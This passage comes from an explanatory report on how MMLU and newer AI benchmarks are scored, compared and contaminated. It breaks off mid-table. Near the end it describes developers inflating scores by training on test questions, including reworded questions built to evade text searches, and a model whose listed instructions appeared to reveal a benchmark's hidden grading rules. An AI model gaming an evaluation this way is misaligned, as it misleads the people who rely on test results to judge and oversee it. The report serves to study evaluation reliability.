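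HELM's ranking, scores and winner all depended heavily on which scenarios were included, and much less on which questions were chosen within each scenario. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking as all of them. But even with every question, models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places, and Perlitz and colleagues concluded that it was pointless at the time to discuss which model was best on HELM.

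Grouping datasets into scenarios also affects the ranking. HELM Classic's scenarios contained 40 smaller datasets, and MMLU's subjects together counted as one scenario. If one model wins on the first two of four datasets and another wins on the last two, they are tied when each dataset counts separately. But if the first two datasets form a single scenario, the second model leads by two scenarios to one. When Perlitz and colleagues counted every dataset separately, the rate at which neighboring top models swapped places fell from 22% to 14%. They also found that model rankings from datasets in the same scenario were no more alike than those from datasets in different scenarios, which weakens the case for grouping them.

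The simulation treats HELM's scenarios as a random draw from many equally good ones. HELM's developers chose them deliberately, so some of the simulated versions, such as one with no summarization, are worse tests than the original. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the instability, but other researchers could reasonably have chosen different scenarios.

HELM Capabilities averages only five scenarios, so each one strongly affects the ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead of 0.005 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the mean score is a lead of 0.025, or 2.5 points, in the sum of the five scores. Removing any scenario on which Gemini led by more than 2.5 points would therefore have put Claude first. Omni-MATH was probably such a scenario.

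Perlitz and colleagues recommend saving money by cutting questions while keeping all the scenarios. Their method, Flash-HELM, first tests a model on a small sample and moves on to larger samples only if the model ranks near the top. On seven models that were not part of the original analysis, it produced ranks close to HELM's with up to 200 times less computation.

### The Rasch model and adaptive testing

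Flash-HELM picks its questions at random, but in June 2025 Stanford CRFM added a method to HELM that picks questions by difficulty. Exam designers have used this idea for decades. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) traces it to work by Lord in 1971.

The method is a response to a weakness of average scores. If one model answers 100 easy questions and another answers 100 hard ones, their averages are not comparable. The Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of each question:

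P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the language model's ability and z is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units higher.

Testing has two phases. In the calibration phase, researchers collect many models' right and wrong answers to many questions and find the question difficulties that best fit those answers. In the adaptive phase, the software starts with a rough guess of a new model's ability, then repeatedly picks the most informative question and updates the guess after the model answers. It stops when the estimate is reliable enough or the budget runs out.

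The information from a question is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance of a correct answer. It is highest, at 0.25, when P is 50%. At 95% it is about 0.05, because the tester already knows the answer will probably be correct. One question at 50% gives about as much information as five at 95%. The 2009 paper proves that, if the Rasch model is correct, choosing the most informative questions makes the ability estimate approach the true ability as the number of questions grows.

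In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on 22 datasets from five HELM leaderboards, including HELM MMLU, with answers from 172 language models. They hid a fifth of the answers and used the Rasch model to predict whether they were correct. On average, it gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this success came from estimating how hard the questions were rather than how good the language models were.

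Truong and colleagues also drew easy and hard sets of 100 questions and scored a model that had not been used in the calibration. The Rasch estimates stayed consistent with the model's ability on the full dataset, while the simple averages often deviated a lot. This is the best evidence for the method. In another experiment, they used results on 50 questions to predict individual answers to 50 others, and the Rasch model scored 0.78 against 0.50 for the average. That comparison is less convincing, because an average gives every question the same chance of a correct answer, so it can't do better than guessing which questions a model will answer correctly.

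In the team's simulation of 200 test-takers, adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection to reach 95% reliability, and up to 86% fewer on some datasets. For a bank of 5,236 safety questions, 31 were enough. These figures may be optimistic, since the simulated test-takers follow the Rasch model exactly, unlike real language models. But adaptive selection also gave more accurate estimates than random selection over the first 200 questions in a test with a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

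When every language model answers the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their average scores, because a model's estimated ability then depends only on how many questions it gets right. Stanford CRFM found that the two rankings were identical on one such dataset. The Rasch model is useful when language models answer different questions, or when testing every model on all of them would be too expensive.

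The method also describes each model with a single ability. When Truong and colleagues allowed a separate ability for each dataset, the prediction score rose from 0.83 to 0.87, so one number captures most of the pattern but misses some real differences in strengths. They also added a term for lucky guesses, which should matter on four-option tests like MMLU, but it did not improve the predictions, perhaps because there were too few language models to estimate it well. The prompt, the solved examples and the use of reasoning still affect the answers, and those effects are included in the Rasch model's estimates of ability or difficulty. Adaptive testing can evaluate the strongest models with fewer questions only if the question bank contains some that they are likely to get wrong.

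## How MMLU scores are used to call a model the state of the art

Developers often base the claim that a model is the state of the art on a comparison of scores from different procedures, as Google did when it launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

On its launch page, Google listed Gemini Ultra's MMLU score as 90.0%, above the 89.8% for human experts and the previous record of 86.4%, held by GPT-4. Google cautioned in a footnote that the scores of earlier models came from different prompting techniques. GPT-4's was an ordinary five-shot score. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives Gemini Ultra's five-shot score as 83.7%, which is 2.7 points below GPT-4's.

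Gemini Ultra reached 90.04% with a method that Google calls uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model writes 32 chains of thought for each question, and the most common answer becomes the final answer if a large enough share of the chains end in it. Otherwise, the software uses the model's greedy answer, which is the one the model assigns the highest probability without any written reasoning.

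If the required share is 60% and 30 of the 32 chains choose "homeostasis" for the anatomy question, that answer counts. If the chains split 13, 9, 6 and 4 on a law question, the leading answer has only 41% of the votes, so the greedy answer counts instead. Google thought a model may do worse by reasoning than by answering directly when its chains of thought contradict each other. Google chose the required share separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions.

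Google also ran GPT-4 through OpenAI's API with the same methods and published the results in the report:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot, each developer's own figure | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Greedy answer, both run by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Majority vote of 32 chains, both run by Google | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
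| 32 chains with routing, both run by Google | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

The 0.2-point gap is well within sampling error, so the models tied on greedy answers. Google could fairly call Gemini Ultra the state of the art in the narrow sense that nobody had reported a higher MMLU score, and it also beat GPT-4 when both used routing. But there was little basis for concluding that it had more knowledge overall than GPT-4. Its lead depended on a method Google introduced in the same report, and the launch page's comparison with 86.4% made that lead look larger than it was.

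Routing combined two methods that scored 84.0% and 85.0% into one that scored 90.0%, which can happen if the methods succeed on different questions. Voting must have gained 6 points of the total score over greedy answers where Gemini Ultra's chains of thought mostly agreed, and greedy answers must have gained 5 points over voting where they disagreed. GPT-4 got nothing extra from routing, so its chains of thought apparently did no worse than its greedy answers even when the chains disagreed.

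Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded within about a week, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft proves that GPT-4 can beat Google Gemini Ultra*. Its researchers used Medprompt, a prompting method they had developed for medical questions, which combines the answers from several calls to the model. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. The researchers then added simpler prompts and a rule for combining all the answers, which raised the score to 90.10%.

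Microsoft's GPT-4 score beat Gemini Ultra's by 0.06 points, or about eight questions out of 14,042, which is far too few to show that either model was better. Outsiders could not check the comparison because Gemini Ultra was not yet generally available and Microsoft's method needed token probabilities that OpenAI's public API did not yet return. Within about a week, Google and Microsoft had published GPT-4 scores ranging from 84.2% to 90.10%, although Microsoft used a November 2023 version that may have differed from the one Google tested.

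### The claim to have passed human experts

Google also announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. On its *Gemini Ultra* page, Google DeepMind makes the stronger claim that the model was the first to outperform human experts. The 89.8% figure for expert performance is only an estimate, so Gemini Ultra was not compared with an actual group of experts.

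Even taken at face value, Gemini Ultra's margin over the expert estimate was 0.24 points, or about 34 questions, which is within sampling error. Without routing, the model scored roughly 5 to 6 points below that estimate.

Google's use of chain of thought is easier to defend, because exam candidates can also work through a problem before choosing an answer. But Gemini Ultra's score also relied on a vote across 32 attempts at each question, which exam candidates do not get. The result supports the more modest claim that Gemini Ultra, using heavy computation, roughly matched an estimate of how strong exam candidates would do.

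### HELM's rerun of 25 models

In May 2024, Mai and Liang published a test of how well developers' MMLU scores held up under common conditions. They ran every test question five-shot and asked for a single letter, adjusting the prompts only for Claude models. Gemini Ultra was not among the 25 models in their comparison. The table covers the 14 with reported scores above 70%:

| Model | Reported | HELM | Difference |
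|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2% | 78.6% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.0% | 75.9% | −3.1 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6% | 77.8% | +0.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 77.5% | 77.4% | −0.1 |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% | 76.2% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.2% | 73.8% | −1.4 |
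| Claude Instant | 73.4% | 68.8% | −4.6 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 73.4% | 74.4% | +1.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8% | 70.0% | −1.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6% | 71.7% | +1.1 |

All eight closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service, scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 models whose weights anyone could download, 13 scored slightly higher on HELM, and the average for all 17 was 0.5 points higher. Mistral 7B was the only one of the 17 that scored much lower, by 3.5 points. In 2024, a ranking based on developers' own figures therefore favored closed models by more than 3 points on average.

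This was enough to change the order of some models. Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn led Meta's Llama 3 70B by 81.2% to 79.5% in reported scores but trailed it by 78.6% to 79.3% on HELM. Claude 2.1 fell from sixth to eleventh. Of the 300 pairs of models, 15 changed order, and in 14 of those a closed model lost its lead. Some of these reversals are within sampling error, including the one between PaLM 2 Unicorn and Llama 3 70B, which are best read as about equal. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 stayed in first and second place, but the gap between them grew from 0.4 points to 2.2.

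Mai and Liang name several practices that make reported scores hard to compare. Some developers used nonstandard prompting, and Mai and Liang cite Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 as uncontrolled. Others disclosed too little about their prompts. The PaLM 2 and GPT-4 papers used internal snapshots of the models, which outsiders cannot obtain, so even the exact prompt might not reproduce the score.

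Mai and Liang did not measure how much each practice contributed to the differences. The largest difference was for Claude 2.1, which scored 5.0 points lower on HELM than its reported 78.5%. Google's Gemini report lists the same 78.5% for Claude 2 with chain of thought. If Claude 2.1's reported score also used chain of thought, most of the drop could come from HELM requiring the model to answer immediately with a letter.

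Independent reruns can also be wrong. Google reported a five-shot score of 71.8% for Gemini Pro. Mai and Liang measured 70.0% for HELM, while another outside team, Akter and colleagues, had measured 65.22%. The gap between the two independent results is larger than the gap between HELM's result and Google's. HELM's figures do have the advantage of all coming from one documented procedure.

### The case for showing a model at its best

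Developers have a reasonable argument for careful prompting. A company that builds a product around a model will adapt its prompts and may pay for several answers to an important question, so the model's best score is more relevant to the company than a score from a generic prompt. Microsoft made this argument for its GPT-4 work and released the code so that customers could use the same techniques. It also recommended measuring a model with simple prompts before adding more expensive methods.

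Epoch AI, which has no models to sell, also compares models by each one's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort. It does this to capture the upper end of their capabilities.

A best-effort score is fair in a comparison if the rival model gets the same effort and readers can see what that effort cost. Google gave the rival model the same effort in its report, but not on its launch page. Neither Google nor Microsoft stated the cost of its record score, and generating 32 chains of thought per question costs far more than generating one letter. The 83.7% score was more useful for someone who will use a model with plain prompts.

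### What developers report now

Developers continued to report MMLU scores into 2025, and OpenAI added MMLU results to simple evals until July. Developers also used MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes MMLU-Pro as one of three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing.

By late 2026, developers were leading with other tests. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. It calls the model the state of the art in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Most of these abilities involve carrying out tasks, which a four-option exam like MMLU can't test.

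In 2023, Google supported its claim to the state of the art with its own MMLU result. It now also uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an outside company that tests models itself. A slide for the Gemini 4 family, which the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog, has a row labeled "Quality" with index scores of 60 for Carbon, 61 for Neon and 54 for Hydrogen.

Scores from an outside tester still depend on the settings used. Neon leads Carbon by one point when Neon runs at "xhigh" effort and Carbon runs at "high", the highest level it offers. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows the two models tied when both run at high effort.

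Different versions of a test also cause confusion. According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), Google reports that Neon scored 56.3% and ranked first on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks that span several business apps. Artificial Analysis gave an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, 78% on its own version, which uses 657 private tasks and gives partial credit. The two percentages therefore don't show which Gemini model is better.

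### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Developers also use the Intelligence Index against each other. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer mocked Google on social media in September 2026, when Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed all of Google's models on the index, where Google's best model ranked tenth.

The Artificial Analysis index includes neither MMLU nor MMLU-Pro. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro in January 2026 because the top models had come too close to a perfect score. It still runs Global MMLU Lite, the smaller multilingual version, but publishes the results in a separate language index.

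With version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved most of the weight to tests with private questions or withheld answers. Four categories count for 25% each:

| Category | Test and weight | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, 15% | Completes business projects from large sets of files |
| | AutomationBench-AA, 5% | Carries out tasks across business apps |
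| | GDP.pdf, 5% | Answers questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, 15% | Changes real software projects |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 10% | Completes tasks on a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, 15% | Carries out research workflows |
| | CritPt v2, hard questions, 10% | Solves research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience, 15% | Answers factual questions without inventing answers |
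| | HLE-Diamond, 10% | Answers expert-level exam questions |

HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, is the closest of these to MMLU. It has 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning, but the model has to write its own answer instead of choosing one of four options. AA-Omniscience also tests knowledge, but it penalizes wrong guesses, whereas guessing on the original MMLU can raise a model's score but never lower it.

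Which model leads the Artificial Analysis index can depend on the tests it includes. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis as scoring GPT-6 Astra at 61 at launch, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice in quick succession. In version 4.3, which upgraded a coding test and added AutomationBench-AA, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53, and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48. The new selection of tests most likely caused the change.

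Effort affects the score even more than it did for Gemini Ultra on MMLU. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much. This 23-point difference is larger than the gap between many models.

In mid-November 2026, the leading scores were:

| Model and effort setting | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | about 62 |
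| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 59 |

The score of 65 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, which also lists the model's cost as $26.54 per task. Neon costs $6.44 per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 62 is calculated from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra's 57.

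Small gaps in this table mean little, because some of the tests are short. Artificial Analysis lists 70 tasks for Terminal-Bench-Science and 40 questions for the physics test. If a model gets 60% on both, the standard errors of its scores are up to about 6 and 8 points. With weights of 15% and 10%, these two tests alone give the index a standard error of up to 1.2 points. The one-point steps between Neon, Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be due to the choice of questions. MMLU scores are much more precise, but they measure a narrower ability.

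### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many more tests and still includes MMLU. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developer-reported scores for the other 14, including MMLU.

No model has scores on all 59 benchmarks, so a plain average would not work. Epoch AI instead uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to fit a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This resembles the Rasch model, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Suppose an old model has an MMLU score but no FrontierMath score, and a new model has the reverse. A third model's scores on both benchmarks show how much harder FrontierMath is, so the other two can be placed on the same scale. In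 practice, many overlapping results provide these links.

Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts each score for guessing and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, for faulty questions:

adjusted score = (score − chance level) / (highest possible score − chance level)

On MMLU, with a chance level of 25% and no correction for errors, a score of 90% becomes 0.65 / 0.75, or 0.87.

MMLU is now useful mainly for ranking older and weaker models. In the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch's staff say they keep old tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag but leave out models from before 2023 because data on them are sparse. A test that nearly all of today's best models pass can still distinguish between models from 2023, so it helps measure progress since then, but it adds very little to a comparison of two frontier models in 2026.

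Relying on developers' MMLU scores introduces the inconsistencies that HELM found. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their most favorable results, and tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report both high and low scores. MMLU also has limited influence on the total because it is one of 59 benchmarks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on the scale and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Scores are often uncertain by several points. Epoch AI puts o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from December 2024, at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, even though Gemini 2.5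 Pro held the record after o1.

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both have ties to Google DeepMind, one of the companies they rank. Epoch AI discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper behind its index's method and that some Google DeepMind researchers helped write it, though Epoch AI controls the index. Artificial Analysis has worked with Google DeepMind to launch a new benchmark. These ties are a reason to value published methods and data, though they do not show bias.

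A third composite ranking, GDPx, had a different leader from the Intelligence Index in November 2026. It comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis and has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology, which the firm chose because it expects frontier models to be most valuable there. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they judged it bad at software engineering.

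## When test questions are in the training data

A high score on a public test is weaker evidence of knowledge if the model may have been trained on the answers. Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or answers, either exact or reworded. MMLU is especially exposed to contamination because most of its questions were already on the web when students collected them, and anyone has been able to download the dataset with its answers since 2020.

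### How test questions reach a model

The oldest way for test questions to enter training data is through the exams they were taken from. A model can be trained on a practice question and its answer from an exam-preparation site, so deleting every copy of MMLU from the training data would not remove that question. Newly released benchmarks can also contain material that models have already been trained on. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) points out that TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, drew heavily on Wikipedia and other pages that could have been in training data before the test came out.

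Test questions also enter training data through copies of the dataset itself. Developers crawl the web for training text, including the code repositories that store benchmark files. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and instruction-tuning datasets, as well as developers who add test questions on purpose to raise their scores.

Training data can also contain reworded or translated test questions. Global MMLU, for example, has put MMLU's questions on the web in 42 languages. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and this text can repeat test questions without anyone intending it. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that a training set generated by GPT-3.5 contained reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval,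 a coding test. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), fragments of solutions and online discussions can still point to the right answer after a developer has deleted the exact questions.

A developer can also tune a model on questions that resemble the test's but aren't in it, such as MMLU's auxiliary training questions. This isn't strictly contamination, because the model hasn't seen the test's answers, and it may have learned some of the subject. But it has also practiced four-option exams, which a rival may not have done, so its higher score may not carry over to other uses.

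### How much contamination can raise a score

Suppose that a model saw 30% of the test questions in training and answers 95% of them correctly, but gets only 75% of the others right:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 75% = 81%

If the model would have got 75% on the whole test without this exposure, its score is six points too high. In general, the inflation is

share of questions seen × (accuracy on them − accuracy on them without exposure)

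The last term is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it in a finished model. The questions a model has seen may be easier than the rest, for instance because they are popular textbook questions. If the model would have answered 90% of them correctly anyway, exposure added only 1.5 points to the score, which is still 81%.

Contamination inflates a strong model's score less than a weak one's. If a model would score 90% without having seen any of the questions, but scores 99% on the 30% that were in its training data, its overall score rises by 2.7 points. That can still change a ranking, since the reported MMLU scores of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were only 0.4 points apart.

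In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 new coding tasks with four options each. The right option depended on an arbitrary private fact, so models could not work it out through programming skill. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task had a result with exposure and one without. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded ones.

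This is good evidence that exposure itself can raise a score, even when the questions are reworded. The size of the gain doesn't carry over to MMLU, because it depends on settings such as how strongly the added training influenced the model, and because a model may know the answer to an MMLU question without having seen the question in training.

### Searching the training text

Developers usually check for contamination by searching for text that the test and the training data share, often n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination in its GPT-3 paper and a shared run of 50 characters in its GPT-4 report. This search is simple and fast, but it requires the training data, which most developers keep secret.

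A search for shared runs of words can miss a test question if the wording changes slightly. The anatomy question "Which of the following terms describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state?" has 14 words. If a web page has "words" in place of "terms", the longest run the two sentences share is nine words, so a search that requires 13 finds no match. The search can also flag unrelated text. Yang and colleagues show two algebra questions that ask about different theorems but match because they have the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True".

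Meta searched Llama 2's training data in this way. Yang and colleagues cite Meta as finding that over 10% of MMLU's test questions were heavily contaminated, while *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a figure of over 16% for contaminated questions. The higher figure probably includes questions with less overlap, so the share depends on how much overlap the developer counts as contamination.

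To catch reworded test questions, Yang and colleagues use software that finds the training passages closest in meaning to each question, then have GPT-4 check whether any of them is the same question. They found 8 to 18% of HumanEval in widely used open training sets, including overlap that earlier searches had missed. The method still requires access to the training data.

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) looks for test questions with a web search engine and in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so it doesn't need access to a model's training data. The share of questions it found ranged from 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice tests. A match shows that models could have been trained on a question, but not that a particular model was. The search also misses questions that appear only in private training data.

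### Guessing a hidden option

Deng and colleagues developed a method for closed models that only requires sending them prompts. They give the model a question with its correct answer, hide one of the wrong options, and ask the model to fill it in. For the anatomy question, the prompt might give homeostasis as the correct answer and anabolism and catabolism as two of the wrong options, and the model would have to supply "tolerance". Knowing anatomy helps little, because the question's author could have chosen many other wrong answers.

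Some wrong options are easy to guess, so Deng and colleagues removed questions with true-or-false options, mathematical symbols or options that closely resembled each other. On the remaining MMLU questions, GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option exactly 57% of the time, ChatGPT 52%, Mistral 7B 1% and Llama 2 13B 0%. As a check, the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on MMLU's test set, and its rate rose to nearly 100%.

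These results suggest that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had seen many of MMLU's questions, either in the dataset or on exam sites. On the five other tests, neither model guessed more than 12% of the hidden options. That comparison is imperfect because some of those tests, such as HellaSwag, have long options, which are harder to reproduce word for word.

The open models may have been trained on test questions despite their low rates. Deng and colleagues found that most of the open models they tried tended to give the correct answer instead of the missing wrong one, whatever the instructions. The method also can't detect when a model learned the right answer from a reworded question with different wrong options.

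*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the method to the newer models Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly guessed hidden options much more often on older public tests, including the machine learning questions in MMLU-Pro, than on newly written questions. But they also guessed some options on the new questions, possibly by following patterns among the visible ones. A hit rate therefore has to be compared with the rate on similar questions that no model could have seen, and Deng and colleagues had no such baseline for MMLU.

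### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

MMLU's files list the questions in a fixed order. A model trained on a file may assign a higher probability to that order than to others, because each question helps it predict the next. If the original order was arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not show this difference. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the difference in a statistical test for contamination.

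In the simplest version, the tester shuffles the questions 99 times and calculates the probability the model gives to each order. If the published order is more probable than all 99 shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that this would happen only once in 100 times with a clean model. A faster and more sensitive version divides the dataset into groups of neighboring questions and calculates for each group

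s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

If s is reliably above zero across the groups, the model has probably seen the file. This method has a known false positive rate, which the other detection methods generally lack. With a cutoff of 0.05, it would wrongly flag about 5% of models that haven't seen the file.

Oren and colleagues tried the test on a small model they had trained on Wikipedia text with several datasets planted in it. The test clearly detected every dataset that appeared at least ten times and missed those that appeared once. In a further experiment, the test became reliable when a dataset appeared about four times.

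MMLU turned out to be an awkward case. The test flagged 14 of its 57 subjects even for models that could not have seen it, such as GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The order of the questions in those files is probably not arbitrary. Oren and colleagues dropped the 14 subjects and combined the results for the rest:

| Model | p-value on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.011 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.014 |
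| Pythia 1.4B | 0.362 |

The first two values suggest mild contamination but don't prove it, because choosing the subjects this way removes the guarantee about false positives. A low p-value also doesn't show how many questions a model has memorized or how many points that added to its score.

The test needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't run it on many of today's commercial models. It also can't detect copies of the source exams, reworded questions, or a copy of the dataset in a different order.

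### What detection can establish

Because these methods detect different traces, researchers sometimes combine them. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applied the order test, the hidden-option test and a third method to 14 models. The third averages the log probabilities of the least probable tokens in a question, because a model that has seen the question should assign fairly high probabilities even to its unusual words.

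*PaCoST* (2024) instead tests whether a model is more confident on original questions than on reworded ones. It sampled 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, including MMLU, and each benchmark showed signs of contamination on at least one model. Another sign of contamination is when a model repeatedly chooses options that the answer key wrongly marks as correct.

Evidence that a model was trained on test questions can be convincing, especially when several detection methods agree, but failing to find any is weak evidence that the training data was clean. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies, which found that no method was consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model.

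### Models that recite the test

The clearest evidence of contamination is a model writing out test questions that were not in its prompt. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four recent open base models ordinary few-shot prompts and let them keep writing after they answered. After answering the first abstract algebra question in MMLU's test set, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next three in order, with their options and correct answers.

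The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, all its options and the right answer. They then recalculated each model's score with the leaked questions marked wrong:

| Base model | MMLU questions leaked | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 6.9% | 86.94% | 80.57% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 0.5% | 84.70% | 84.21% |
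| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | Under 0.1% | 84.15% | 84.06% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Under 0.1% | 81.10% | 81.05% |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but this drop overstates how much the leak raised its MMLU score, because ERNIE would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. The two scores imply that it got about 92% of the leaked questions right and 87% of the others. If the leaked questions were no easier than the rest, exposure added only about 0.4 points, and ERNIE would still be first without them.

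The true effect could be larger, since the method finds only the questions a model recites in full. For MMLU, the software stopped each model after 256 tokens, which is too few to reproduce the long passages in some history questions. ERNIE may also have memorized answers without being able to recite the questions.

On GPQA, leakage seems to have mattered much more. ERNIE recited 34.6% of the questions and scored 59.2% overall, about 8 points above the next best model. The figures imply that it got 76% of the recited questions right but only 50% of the others, about the same as the other models' scores on the full test. Its lead may therefore come entirely from questions it had seen.

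Contamination also affects newer tests in which models carry out tasks. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a program checks each result against rules that the model does not see. Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to list its instructions. For 34 of 66 tasks, the list appeared to include one of the hidden rules, compared with 6 of 66 for the older Kimi K3. In a music task, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the program checked, which were not in the instructions. A language model judged most of these matches, so the counts are approximate, but the increase between versions is large.

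### Training on reworded questions

Yang and colleagues tested how far deliberate contamination could raise a score without being noticed. They had a language model reword MMLU's test questions until a text search no longer matched them to the originals, then trained Llama 2 on the results. In a second experiment, they translated the questions into Chinese:

| Added training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
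|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 54.8% |
| Test questions and options reworded in English | 82.0% | 85.9% |
| Test questions and options translated into Chinese | 74.3% | 80.9% |

Training on the reworded questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 31 points, to within a point of GPT-4's reported 86.4%. A developer could therefore make a mediocre model appear to rival the best one, and a standard search of the training data would not detect the reworded questions.

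Accidental contamination is unlikely to have such a large effect. The models were trained on the whole reworded test 16 times in a final stage of training, with little other text to make them forget it. A few copies among trillions of tokens from the web would have a much weaker influence.

### Testing models on new questions

If contamination inflates MMLU scores, models should do worse on similar questions they have not seen. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-CF, a replacement test, to reduce contamination. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites, filtered them for quality and difficulty, and kept 20,000. They then reworded the questions, shuffled the options and, about half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They published half of the questions and kept the rest secret.

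All the models in this selection scored much lower on the secret half of MMLU-CF than on MMLU:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Difference | Change in rank among these eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
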